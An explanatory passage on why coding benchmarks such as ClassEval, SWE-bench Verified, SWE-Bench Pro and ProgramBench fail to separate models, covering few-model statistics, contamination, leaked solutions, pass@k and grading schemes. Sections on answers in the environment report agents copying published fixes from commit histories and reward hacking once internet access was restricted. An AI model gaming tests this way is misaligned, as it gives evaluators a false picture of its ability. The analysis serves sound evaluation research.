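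One HumanEval+ task asks for a function that replaces spaces with underscores, except that a run of more than two spaces becomes a single dash. Developers gave it a median time of five minutes. Its difficulty for the models was 0.96, because they tended to merge the two rules and put a dash and underscores in the same place. Developers rated writing XML files as moderately hard, but it was very easy for the models.

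An SQL task about ages scored 1 on the developers' scale and 4 on the models'. This gap may not mean that SQL is a weakness peculiar to models, because the developers only estimated the time and never had to write code or match the exact string in a test. A missing detail could therefore lower the models' scores without affecting the developers' estimates.

Later work has found a closer link between how hard tasks are for people and for models. *Agent psychometrics* cites a study in which the estimated difficulty of tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the time people took to complete them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor agreement found by Tambon and colleagues, because completion times are more reliable than guesses, and a set of tasks ranging from minutes to many hours can show a trend that is hard to see among short functions. The poor agreement is still a good reason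 not to choose tasks for a benchmark like ClassEval on developers' estimates alone.

### How much five models can establish

The correlation between a task's scores and the models' abilities shows how little five models can pin down. Statisticians usually calculate an interval for a correlation r by converting it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. A correlation of 0.5 gives z = 0.55. With five models the standard error is 0.71, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.84 to 1.94. Converted back, this means a correlation anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.96. The task might separate models almost perfectly, or it might favour the weaker ones. With 100 models, the interval narrows to between 0.34 and 0.63. The formula is only approximate for such a small group, but it gives a fair idea of the problem: with five models, a correlation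 has to exceed about 0.88 before the interval excludes zero.

The discriminant itself is no easier to estimate. In the beta-distributed model, it is the slope of a straight line if both the expected score and the ability are in log-odds. Suppose five models have abilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and their scores on a task scatter around the line by 0.4 in log-odds, or about 10 percentage points near a score of one half. The standard error of the slope is then

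0.4 / √Σ(x − x̄)² = 0.4 / 0.95 = 0.42,

where x is the log-odds of each ability. With only five points, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, so an estimated discriminant of 1 could really be anything from about −0.3 to 2.3. That range includes the SQL average of 0.61 and both benchmark medians. The calculation even treats the abilities as known, although they come from the same scores.

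A scatter of 10 points is realistic for this design. If all 90 programs were independent, the standard error of a pass rate near one half would be about 5 points. But five programs written from the same prompt are likely to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the 90 programs would amount to 18 independent results, and the standard error would be about 12 points. Some of this variation cancels out in comparisons between models because they all received the same prompts.

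Averaging three tasks on the same topic would reduce the standard error of the discriminant from 0.42 to 0.24 if their errors were independent. They aren't, so the reduction is smaller. A model that saw a lot of SQL in training will probably do better on all the SQL tasks than its overall ability suggests, and adding more SQL tasks won't average that effect away. In ClassEval, a topic's three tasks can also come from just two classes, so an unclear class description could affect two of the three tasks.

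The five models aren't fully independent either. MagiCoder 6.7B is a fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek-Coder model, and the two tied in ability. Counting them as one leaves four models, and the interval for a correlation of 0.5 then runs from −0.89 to 0.99. GPT-3.5 is also the only one that isn't a small open model, so a pattern in its output, such as adding unrequested checks, can change the slope of a whole topic.

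Picking out the most striking topics adds to the uncertainty. With 38 topics and such noisy averages, a few would probably look unusually good or bad at separating models even if the topics didn't differ. A finding about a topic chosen because it stood out needs to be confirmed on a second set of models.

Simulations by Jiang and colleagues also bear on this. They found that estimates of item parameters could be unreliable when based on a small set of models, although they did not test the estimation tool that Tambon and colleagues used. Of the four tools they compared, those fast enough for large benchmarks could also give unreliable rankings of the models. Bulut cites the study as a warning that item parameters are estimated poorly even with 30 test takers, and Tambon and colleagues had five.

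According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues recommend simulating results from a fitted model and checking whether the fit recovers the values put in. Bulut did this with simulated leaderboards of roughly 27 or 54 runs each, and the estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But his model gives every task the same slope, so this shows only that a few dozen runs are enough to estimate difficulties, not discriminants, which are harder to estimate. A similar check for Tambon and colleagues' data would show how often a topic with a true discriminant of 1 is estimated at 0.61 with five models.

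Some of these findings about topics are firmer than others. Statistics and file reading were easy for these models, which is clear without a fitted slope, and later models are very unlikely to do worse on them. The explanation for the course-adding task comes from reading the programs, which is better evidence than the negative average. The contrast between sequences and strings to numbers is plausible but needs testing on more models. The SQL result is the weakest because it depends on an uncertain slope and on prompts that may have lacked necessary information.

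### One ability or several

The beta-distributed model also gives each code model a single ability, which may be too simple, and even testing a large number of models wouldn't remove that uncertainty. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), a study of question answering by people and AI systems, illustrates the assumption with a history question that is harder than a science question. If ability were single, anyone who could answer the history question should also be able to answer the science question, but a historian who knows no science could answer only the history question.

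Code models can also violate the assumption of a single ability. A small model trained heavily on database code could beat a stronger general model on SQL and lose to it almost everywhere else. A fit with a single ability would then give the SQL tasks low or negative discriminants, even though they separate models very well by skill at SQL. Those tasks could be the most useful in the benchmark for someone choosing a model to write database queries.

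Some item response models include several abilities and give each task a separate slope for each one, so with two abilities a task has three parameters (two slopes and a difficulty). Five scores per task are far too few to estimate these reliably. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used results from 192 models on more than 5,000 safety questions to investigate how many abilities were involved. With that many models, a researcher can also split them into two halves, fit each half separately and see whether the same tasks get high discriminants. Five models are too few for this check because they would split into groups of two and three.

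However, a low discriminant alone isn't evidence of a separate ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that correlations between tests appear when the difficulties of their items produce enough variance in the population tested. All five code models did well on the statistics tasks, so their scores varied little. Those tasks could require the same ability as the sequence tasks and still show almost no relation to it. SQL is a better candidate for a separate ability because its scores had plenty of room to vary.

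### What newer studies add

Newer studies of code models have examined individual tasks and groups of tasks, but they don't provide better topic discriminants. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examines the results of six models on four widely used sets of programming tasks (HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench). It looks closely at 114 tasks and reports both recurring weaknesses in the models and problems in the design of the benchmarks. These findings are consistent with the mixture of causes behind the negative discriminants, but slopes estimated from six models would be almost as uncertain as slopes estimated from five.

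More recently, Liang and colleagues tested eight models on the repaired version of ClassEval. None got more than 59% of the classes completely right without seeing any tests, or more than 71% when it could run tests and correct its code, so the benchmark as a whole was not saturated for those models. Liang and colleagues don't break the scores down by Tambon and colleagues' topics, so it remains unknown whether SQL was still among the harder ones after the repair.

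For larger software tasks, the closest comparison comes from SWE-bench Verified, where tasks can be roughly grouped by project. Bulut found that the project explained only 7% of the variance in task difficulty across 166 runs. Tasks from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, were clearly easier than those from the astronomy package astropy, while the other projects differed less clearly. A project isn't a topic in Tambon and colleagues' sense, since it can contain everything from file handling to numerical code, but the result shows how much difficulty can vary within a seemingly natural group of tasks. Bulut's analysis of projects gives every task the same slope, so it can't show whether some projects separate models better than others.

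## Why do all models pass some tasks?

The simplest reason is that the task is much too easy for every model tested. For example, models with abilities −1 and +1 nearly always passed the invented task with difficulty −4 and discriminant 3. The same task would separate models with abilities −5 and −3 almost perfectly, since the logistic formula gives them expected scores of 5% and 95%.

Models can also all pass a task because the instructions contain the answer, because the solution was in their training data, or because they can access a copy of it while they work. Tests that accept wrong answers have a similar effect. In a table of results, these passes look the same as passes by models that solved the task themselves.

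### Tasks that are easy only for strong models

Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified no longer separate the best systems but still separate weaker ones. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten of their 134 submissions all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks. The weakest submission solved only two tasks, so it failed at least 283 of those 285. Across all 134 submissions, the tasks on which the top ten all got the same result had a mean discriminant of 2.52, compared with 1.82 for the tasks on which their results differed.

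Most of the 285 tasks are probably easy. Before any of these systems existed, human annotators estimated how long each fix would take. They put 49% of the 285 tasks at under 15 minutes, compared with only 14% of the 51 tasks that none of the top ten solved. They put none of the 285 at over four hours. These estimates don't rule out memorisation, because quick fixes are often short, and short fixes are easier to memorise.

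The same thing happens on SWE-Bench Pro, designed as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the benchmark and kept 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 fails four of them and Claude Fable 5.1 fails about six, so at most about ten tasks can separate these two. Claude Haiku 5.5 fails about 82, so both stronger models pass at least about 72 tasks that Haiku fails.

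### Answers in the instructions

SWE-bench takes its instructions from real issues, and people who report a bug sometimes include the fix. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined the 251 patches that GPT-4, running in the scaffold SWE-agent, wrote that passed all the tests on the full SWE-bench. In 82 cases (33%), the issue or the comments below it spelled out the solution. One issue from the mathematics library SymPy contained the exact code change. The share was also 33% on SWE-bench Verified (37 of 112 passes), because the engineers who screened that subset weren't looking for leaked solutions.

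The share may be lower in other set-ups. Aleithan and colleagues counted solutions in the comments, which they say the models received, but in the procedure OpenAI describes, the model receives only the issue text. They also studied the passes of only one system, so their results can't show whether the leaks narrowed the gap between that system and others.

Using newer tasks doesn't solve this problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the model has legitimate access to the instructions, so it makes no difference when its training ended. As an easy check, the paper suggests grading an agent that only repeats each instruction as its answer. On one large benchmark, this check exposed real defects.

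Leaks can also come from instructions written specially for a benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro adds human-written requirements to each issue, and Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks whose instructions gave away details of the solution or the tests. One set of instructions specified which error-handling block to change and in which function. The repaired version lists only the errors the program must raise. Fair requirements are often hard to distinguish from leaks. Engineers rejected the automated warnings on 45 tasks, and 26 of those warnings had claimed a leak. Cutting too much from a prompt can also remove something the tests require, as may have happened with the SQL tasks.

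### How contamination shrinks a gap

Contamination is the exposure of a model to a benchmark's problems or solutions during training. Suppose that a share c of a model's attempts at a task succeed because it recalls the solution, and that the rest succeed at its usual rate p. The observed pass rate is then

p′ = c + (1 − c)p.

If c is 0.6 for two models with usual pass rates of 0.3 and 0.8, their observed rates are 0.72 and 0.92, so the gap falls from 50 percentage points to 20. Subtracting one model's formula from the other's shows that equal exposure always multiplies the gap by 1 − c.

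The smaller gap is also harder to detect. The number of attempts needed to distinguish two pass rates is roughly proportional to the sum of their variances, each p(1 − p), divided by the square of the gap. In this example that quantity rises from 1.48 to 6.88, so an evaluator needs between four and five times as many attempts.

The three-parameter logistic model in item response theory uses a version of this formula, where p is the usual S-shaped curve and c is normally the chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer. The curve starts at c instead of zero, and its slope where ability equals difficulty drops from a/4 to (1 − c)a/4. The two-parameter model has no c, so fitting it to contaminated results will tend to make the task look easier, less discriminating or both.

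Models rarely have exactly the same exposure, and unequal exposure can do more than shrink the gap between their scores. The table applies the formula to two invented models, A and B.

| Usual rate, A | Usual rate, B | Recall, A | Recall, B | Observed rate, A | Observed rate, B | B's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 8 |
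| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.80 | −6 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 20 |

If only the weaker model was trained on the solution, it outscores the stronger one when it recalls the fix in more than 71% of attempts. In the last row, this exposure gives one of two equally good models a 20-point lead.

The formula assumes that models are as likely to recall a fix on attempts that would otherwise have failed as on attempts that would have passed anyway. If models mostly recall fixes they could have written themselves, contamination inflates their scores by less than the formula gives.

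### OpenAI's probe

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the instructions don't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that Django had perhaps added such a parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2.

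OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's public release notes, so GPT-5.2 could have had it without seeing the benchmark. The knowledge still gave the model an advantage on a test that other good programmers would fail. A model can sometimes guess a missing name, so the 31 passes aren't a count of memorised solutions.

In February 2026, OpenAI published the results of a more systematic probe. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. It had 15 turns to try different prompts and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new task-specific information had appeared. Where the evidence of memorization looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't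 revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

All three models reproduced benchmark material. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the reference solution adds. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed in an Astropy task and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. These three examples show that each model had seen some of the material, but not how much of its score came from memory.

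The GPT-5.2 example shows how hard it is to tell memory from skill. According to the hint, a login method shouldn't query the database when the username is None. Any competent programmer could write that half of the fix from the hint alone. The other half, the same check on the password, is better evidence of memory because it wasn't in the hint. But a model with no memory of the fix might still have solved the task.

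A successful recall probe proves exposure, but not that the model used its memory to solve the task or would have failed without it. A model may also be contaminated even if the probe fails, since a different prompt might have worked.

### Controlled tests of memory

To find out how much memory contributes, researchers need to compare results on the benchmark with results on other issues. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) used issues from two other sets of Python projects. BeetleBox is a collection of bugs from projects outside SWE-bench, and SWE-rebench is a regularly updated set of newer issues. They gave Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 only the text of each issue, with no code or file names, and asked which files the fix would change.

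| Benchmark | Issues | Named all the files (Claude 3.5 / 3.7) | Named at least one (Claude 3.5 / 3.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 65% / 63% | 73% / 71% |
| BeetleBox | 500 | 12% / 12% | 43% / 45% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 17% / 19% | 35% / 39% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 12% / 8% | 34% / 30% |

Memory is a plausible explanation for these large differences, but it may not account for all of them. If fixes in the other benchmarks typically involve more files, naming all of them is harder there even for a model with no memory of any benchmark. The gap is much smaller when a model only has to name at least one correct file. When the models also received a list of the project's files, Claude 3.5 did this for 87% of the January 2025 issues and 84% of those in SWE-bench Verified, so the advantage on SWE-bench Verified disappeared on that measure. The models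 may also know Django's layout better than that of less famous projects without having memorised any particular fix.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by disguising the SWE-bench Verified tasks themselves. It reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what the code does. If the models relied only on general skill, the disguise should have made little difference. The last column of the table gives the value of c that would explain each drop, calculated with the contamination formula by treating the benchmark as a single task.

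| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in points | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 0.18 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points on 300 tasks chosen for their strong signs of leakage.

The implied values of c are far below the share of tasks on which the models showed some memory. In a separate experiment, Chen, Yang and colleagues revealed each issue piece by piece and had experts check the models' replies for details not yet shown. Every model recalled something specific on more than 65% of the tasks, and patch or test content on more than 18%. Much of what the models remembered evidently didn't determine whether they passed. But the estimates of c are rough, because the disguise may leave some memories intact and may also remove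 ordinary knowledge of the project.

Renaming files and functions had the largest effect, lowering the scores of the three models in the table by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own. Rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points and didn't lower the other two. This suggests that the models depended more on familiar names than on the wording of the issue. An experienced Django developer would also work more slowly in a copy of Django with all the names changed. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but made the same fix.

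To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise did not make the tasks harder, but the numbers are so small that a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks.

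The disguise also changed the gaps between models. DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4-mini grew from 26 points to 31, as the formula would predict if contamination had been shrinking the lead. But DeepSeek also explored the code more thoroughly, which may have made it less dependent on familiar names. GPT-5.4-mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 to 0.6 behind, but both differences are too small to show that the order changed.

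*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes testing for memorisation without changing the tasks, by comparing a model's answers across separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution will be the same each time while a reasoned one will vary. But a model would also give the same answer every time if a task had only one obvious fix, so this test is least useful on very easy tasks. Liu and colleagues tested for contamination by checking whether the top ten systems did better on older tasks, and found no detectable effect. But all the tasks predate the release of SWE-bench in 2023, so recent models could have seen any of them in training, and comparing older and newer tasks may reveal little.

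### Solutions in the working environment

A model can pass a task without remembering the fix if it can find the fix while working. SWE-Bench Pro's public environments contained later project history, including fixes, and an agent with internet access could also find fixes online. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) estimates that the leaked history raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9 points.

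According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from commit histories. The version history in the firm's *Coding Agent Index Methodology* confirms the removal in June 2026 but doesn't give the reason. The order of the leading agents changed afterwards, but this can't be attributed to copying alone because the firm also added a different set of tasks.

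Copying is easier to study than memory because evaluators can block access to the solutions and run the tasks again. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it passed. With access blocked, it still passed 237 of them. The model could therefore solve about two-thirds of these tasks by itself, and copying had added roughly 114 passes, or 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. Some of the 114 may have been lost to ordinary variation between runs.

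Models don't all benefit equally from access to known fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares scores on SWE-bench Multilingual before and after the coding-tool company Cursor blocked that access. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 79.2% to 71.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, from 76.3% to 76.1%. Composer went from about 3 points ahead to more than 4 points behind. Some of its drop may not have come from losing the ability to copy fixes, because restricting internet access can also block legitimate help such as documentation.

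In the tests of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, agents had no access to the internet or to the later project history, but evaluators can't block a model's memory. The original fixes are older than the models, so Opus 5's score of 99.4% could include some solutions from its training data.

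## Why do all models fail some tasks that are sound?

A task that every model fails is as useless for ranking them as one they all pass. Sometimes the task is at fault, for instance because its tests reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. But models also fail tasks with complete instructions and fair tests. The task may be too hard for all of them, or need so many correct steps that even good models rarely finish it. The grading may give no credit for a nearly complete solution. The models may also all lack knowledge, a tool or time that the task requires. These causes overlap, but an evaluator would have to make a different change for each one before the models' scores would differ.

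### A floor depends on the models tested

Scores are at the floor when every model gets zero or close to it. A very hard task can start to separate models when the comparison includes a much stronger one, just as a very easy task does when it includes a much weaker one.

Real models show the same pattern. *Code Generation with Small Language Models* (Souza, Gheyi and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open models on 280 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Each model submitted three Python programs per problem. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one of the three passed.

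| Model | All problems | Strings | Binary search | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.1% | 34.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.4% | 37.9% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.6% | 51.7% | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 23.9% | 48.3% | 12.2% | 33.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 63.6% | 75.9% | 61.5% | 66.7% |

Combinatorics separates the five models widely, but it would have looked too hard to separate any models if the study had covered only Llama and Gemma 2. The percentages are all multiples of one ninth, so the topic probably had nine problems, and the models solved zero, zero, one, three and six of them. The difference between zero and one could easily be luck, but the difference between zero and six is unlikely to be.

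### Many steps that must all succeed

Models can score near zero on a long task even when each step is easy for them. Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each one right with probability r, the steps are independent, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The probability of success is then rⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 1 step | 8 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 85% | 27% | 0.15% |
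| 0.90 | 90% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 66% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 67% |

The same long task can hide the differences between weak models and magnify those between strong ones. Over 40 steps, the model with a reliability of 0.90 is about ten times as likely to succeed as the one with 0.85, but if each makes one attempt, there is a 98% chance that both fail. The gap between their success rates is 5 points on a single step, 16 points over eight steps and 1.3 points over 40. For the two most reliable models, a gap of 4 points on one step becomes 54 points over 40.

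In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), nine models built 17 web products through a long series of feature requests, and a build counted as a success only if it passed all its test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Each product had 32 plans on average (544 in total), so if each plan failed independently 2% of the time, 52% of builds would be fully working. The best result was somewhat higher, perhaps because failures tend to cluster in the same builds.

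Across three releases of one model family, the share of working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%. With 32 independent plans, raising the success rate on each from 90% to 98% would be enough to cause that increase.

The formula underestimates success in real work, because agents run their code, notice some mistakes and fix them. If a model repairs half its mistakes, per-step reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.90 rise to 0.925 and 0.95, and the success rates over 40 steps rise to 4% and 13%. A scaffold that lets models test their own work can therefore raise scores on a task above near zero.

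### More attempts and pass@k

Repeated attempts also bring small success rates into view. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 64 attempts per task, the weaker model's 0.15% success rate gives it about a 9% chance of passing at least once, and the stronger model's 1.5% rate gives it about a 61% chance. On any one task, the chance that the stronger model passes at least once while the weaker one never does is still only 56%. Over 20 such tasks, though, the stronger model would solve about twelve on average and the weaker one about two.

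Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a number of attempts, n, of which c passed. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average when k is above 1. The standard estimator, which comes from the paper that introduced HumanEval, avoids this bias:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of sets of k attempts in which nothing passed. With ten attempts and one pass, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 50%, whereas the simpler method gives 41%. The estimator needs at least k attempts. If no attempt passed, it gives zero for every k, even though the true rate may be higher.

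The estimator assumes that attempts at a task are independent and share one success rate. That assumption fails if the sampling settings make the model return the same answer every time, if the model can see its earlier attempts, or if one machine fault spoils several attempts. If the evaluator varies the wording of the prompt, attempts with the same wording tend to succeed or fail together. If a model misreads the instructions almost every time, its attempts can still be independent, but its success rate is so low that extra attempts help little.

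The formula also fails when an evaluator applies it to a benchmark average. Phi-4 got 48.3% of the Codeforces problems right with one attempt. If it had that chance on every problem, it would have solved 86% within three attempts, but Souza and colleagues report 63.6%. The model solved some problems repeatedly and others hardly ever, and second and third attempts helped little with the problems it hardly ever solved.

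A large k hides differences between models on easier tasks. With 64 attempts, success rates of 10% and 50% both become about 99.9% or higher. A stricter measure works better when success rates are high. Snorkel AI (2026) reports pass^3, the share of tasks that a model solves on all three trials, alongside pass@1 and pass@3. If attempts are independent, models with success rates of 90% and 98% on a task would score 73% and 94% on pass^3, but nearly 100% on pass@3.

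### All-or-nothing grading

A long list of tests can have the same effect as a long chain of steps. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Hidden tests compare the new program's behaviour with the original's, and a model resolves a task only by passing all of them.

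The median task has 770 tests. If they were independent, a model would need about a 99.9% chance of passing each one to have a roughly even chance of resolving the task. At 99%, its chance would be 0.04%. These figures exaggerate the problem because real tests overlap, so a single bug or correct function can decide the results of dozens of them.

None of the nine models in the May 2026 paper resolved any task. The tasks appear largely sound. The original program passes every test, and a model can run it to find out what any command should produce. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no tests that used options missing from the documentation. Tasks of this kind may still have room for improvement. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new ones, adds controls for duplicated tests, faulty environments and unfairness.

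Six days after the paper's date, Lieret (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task. It succeeded at two reasoning-effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. In June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reported that AI could rebuild entire programs without the source code on a similar benchmark by Epoch AI. Language models can therefore rebuild some programs, although the largest may be much harder than the ones they have managed.

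Yang and colleagues also counted the tasks on which a model passed at least 95% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 3.0% of tasks, Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models, from GPT-5 mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so on none. A 95% threshold is still a pass/fail rule, so it separates some models but leaves others tied at zero. The share of tests passed, which has no threshold, differed considerably between the models. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* page, these fractional scores are available for each task, so researchers can check which tasks separate models even when no model passes every test.

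### What partial credit adds

Partial credit can make it much easier to separate the two models with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.90. Suppose each makes one attempt at 20 tasks of 40 steps. With all-or-nothing grading, there is a 72% chance that neither model passes any task. If the grader awards the share of steps completed correctly, the models average 85% and 90%, and that gap is about three times its standard error. This assumes that a mistake in one step doesn't prevent credit for later ones, which is often untrue of software.

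In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) compared stricter and more lenient grading of the same work. Their 36 problems have 196 checkpoints in total, and at each one an agent must extend its own earlier code to meet a new specification. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files, and later checkpoints add more languages and more complex searches. A strict solve requires passing every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so an early mistake can make the agent fail all the later checkpoints too. An isolated solve leaves out the earlier tests. A core solve requires passing only the tests of functions that the specification explicitly mentions or shows.

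No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem, partly because Orlanski and colleagues had removed problems that leading agents could solve in a single attempt. The table shows how far apart the 15 models score on each of the three measures. The last column is based on a standard 95% test for the difference between two proportions, applied to each pair of models. The test treats the checkpoints as independent, which they aren't, so the counts are rough.

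| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score | Pairs of models separated, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.0% | 14.8% | 34 |
| Isolated | 4.1% | 28.1% | 47 |
| Core | 28.1% | 67.3% | 64 |

Core scores separate almost twice as many pairs of models as strict scores do. For example, GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 both have a strict score of 9.7%, but their core scores are 40.3% and 67.3%. Near the top, however, models can have similar core scores but different strict scores. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 14.8% to 8.2% on strict solves, but only by 66.8% to 65.8% on core solves. Both models usually get the main functions working, but GPT-5.5 more often gets everything else right too.

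The pattern is much the same with newer models. In a November 2026 version of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 14.8% on strict solves and 65.8% on core solves. GPT-6 Astra leads on strict solves with 16.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 on core solves with 74.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol on isolated solves with 32.1%. These leads amount to only a few checkpoints and could be due to chance, but a reader who looks only at the top-ranked model will see a different one for each measure.

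Partial credit can also distort a comparison. When the score is the share of tests passed, each feature counts in proportion to its number of tests, whatever its importance. If a payroll task has 80 tests of help messages and 20 of calculations, a program that prints perfect help but pays everyone the wrong amount could score 80%, while one that pays everyone correctly but has a formatting error in every help message would score 20%. Duplicated tests also give extra weight to whatever they check.

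Yang and colleagues recommend using the share of tests passed only to compare models, because a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw and the share doesn't reliably track how much of the program works. The payroll example suggests that even comparisons between models need care. A designer can reduce the problem by grouping tests by feature and weighting the groups by importance, but the weights are a matter of judgement, as is the choice of core tests in SlopCodeBench.

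Partial credit does not fully remove the effects of earlier mistakes either. The core pass rate in Orlanski and colleagues' study fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The later specifications may be harder, but the agents were also building on their own flawed code.

### Limits that all the models share

Sometimes every model fails a sound task because of a limitation they all share. Suppose a task requires a software library released after all the models finished training, and the environment has neither its documentation nor internet access. The task may be fair, since a programmer who knows the library could solve it, but strong and weak models alike would have to guess the names of its functions. With the documentation, the stronger models might well do better than the weaker ones.

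Limits on working time can have the same effect. If a task takes at least 100 steps and the scaffold stops after 80, every model scores zero. SWE-rebench, the collection of recent issues used for comparison in the memory tests, dropped its 80-step limit because it had begun to hold back newer models. It also reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B nearly doubled its share of solved tasks when set to high reasoning effort. A low setting can therefore make a model score zero on tasks that it could solve at a higher one.

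The models may all be limited by the scaffold they run in. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by staff of the software company Tessl, lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The scores range from 58.0% to 79.8%, but they are leaderboard entries from different organisations, so other settings may have varied too. Similarly, on the SlopCode Bench leaderboard, GLM 5.1 has a core score of 40.3% in the scaffold Claude Code and 20.4% in OpenCode. An evaluator who ran every model in a poor scaffold could easily mistake the scaffold's weaknesses for a weakness of all the models.

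The required programming language can also matter. Codeforces rejects programs that run too slowly, and Python is slower than C++. When Souza and colleagues added three C++ attempts per problem to Phi-4's three in Python, the model solved 73.6% of the problems, up from 63.6%. Part of that gain probably came from having six attempts instead of three. With C++ alone it solved 61.1%, slightly fewer than with Python, so the two languages helped on different problems.

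On ProgramBench, the step and time limits don't seem to explain most of the failures. Each model could take 1,000 steps and six hours per task, but GPT-5.4 made only 16 calls on average and Opus 4.7 made 93. Sonnet 4.6 made 475, at an average cost of $27 per task, and resolved no tasks. A higher step limit would have made little difference to GPT-5.4, which nearly always stopped early. Instructions or a scaffold that kept it testing its program against the original might have helped more.

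## How do faulty tests and instructions hide differences between models?

Tests can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. These mistakes bring the scores of strong and weak models closer together when they affect all models equally, and can also put the models in the wrong order when they affect some more than others. Researchers have found both mistakes in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and attempts to correct them on SWE-bench Verified have changed the ranking of the leading agents.

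### How grading errors shrink a gap

Suppose a model solves a task correctly in a share p of its attempts. The tests reject a share r of correct solutions and accept a share f of wrong ones. The model passes with a correct solution in p(1 − r) of its attempts and with a wrong one in (1 − p)f of them. The evaluator therefore sees a pass rate of

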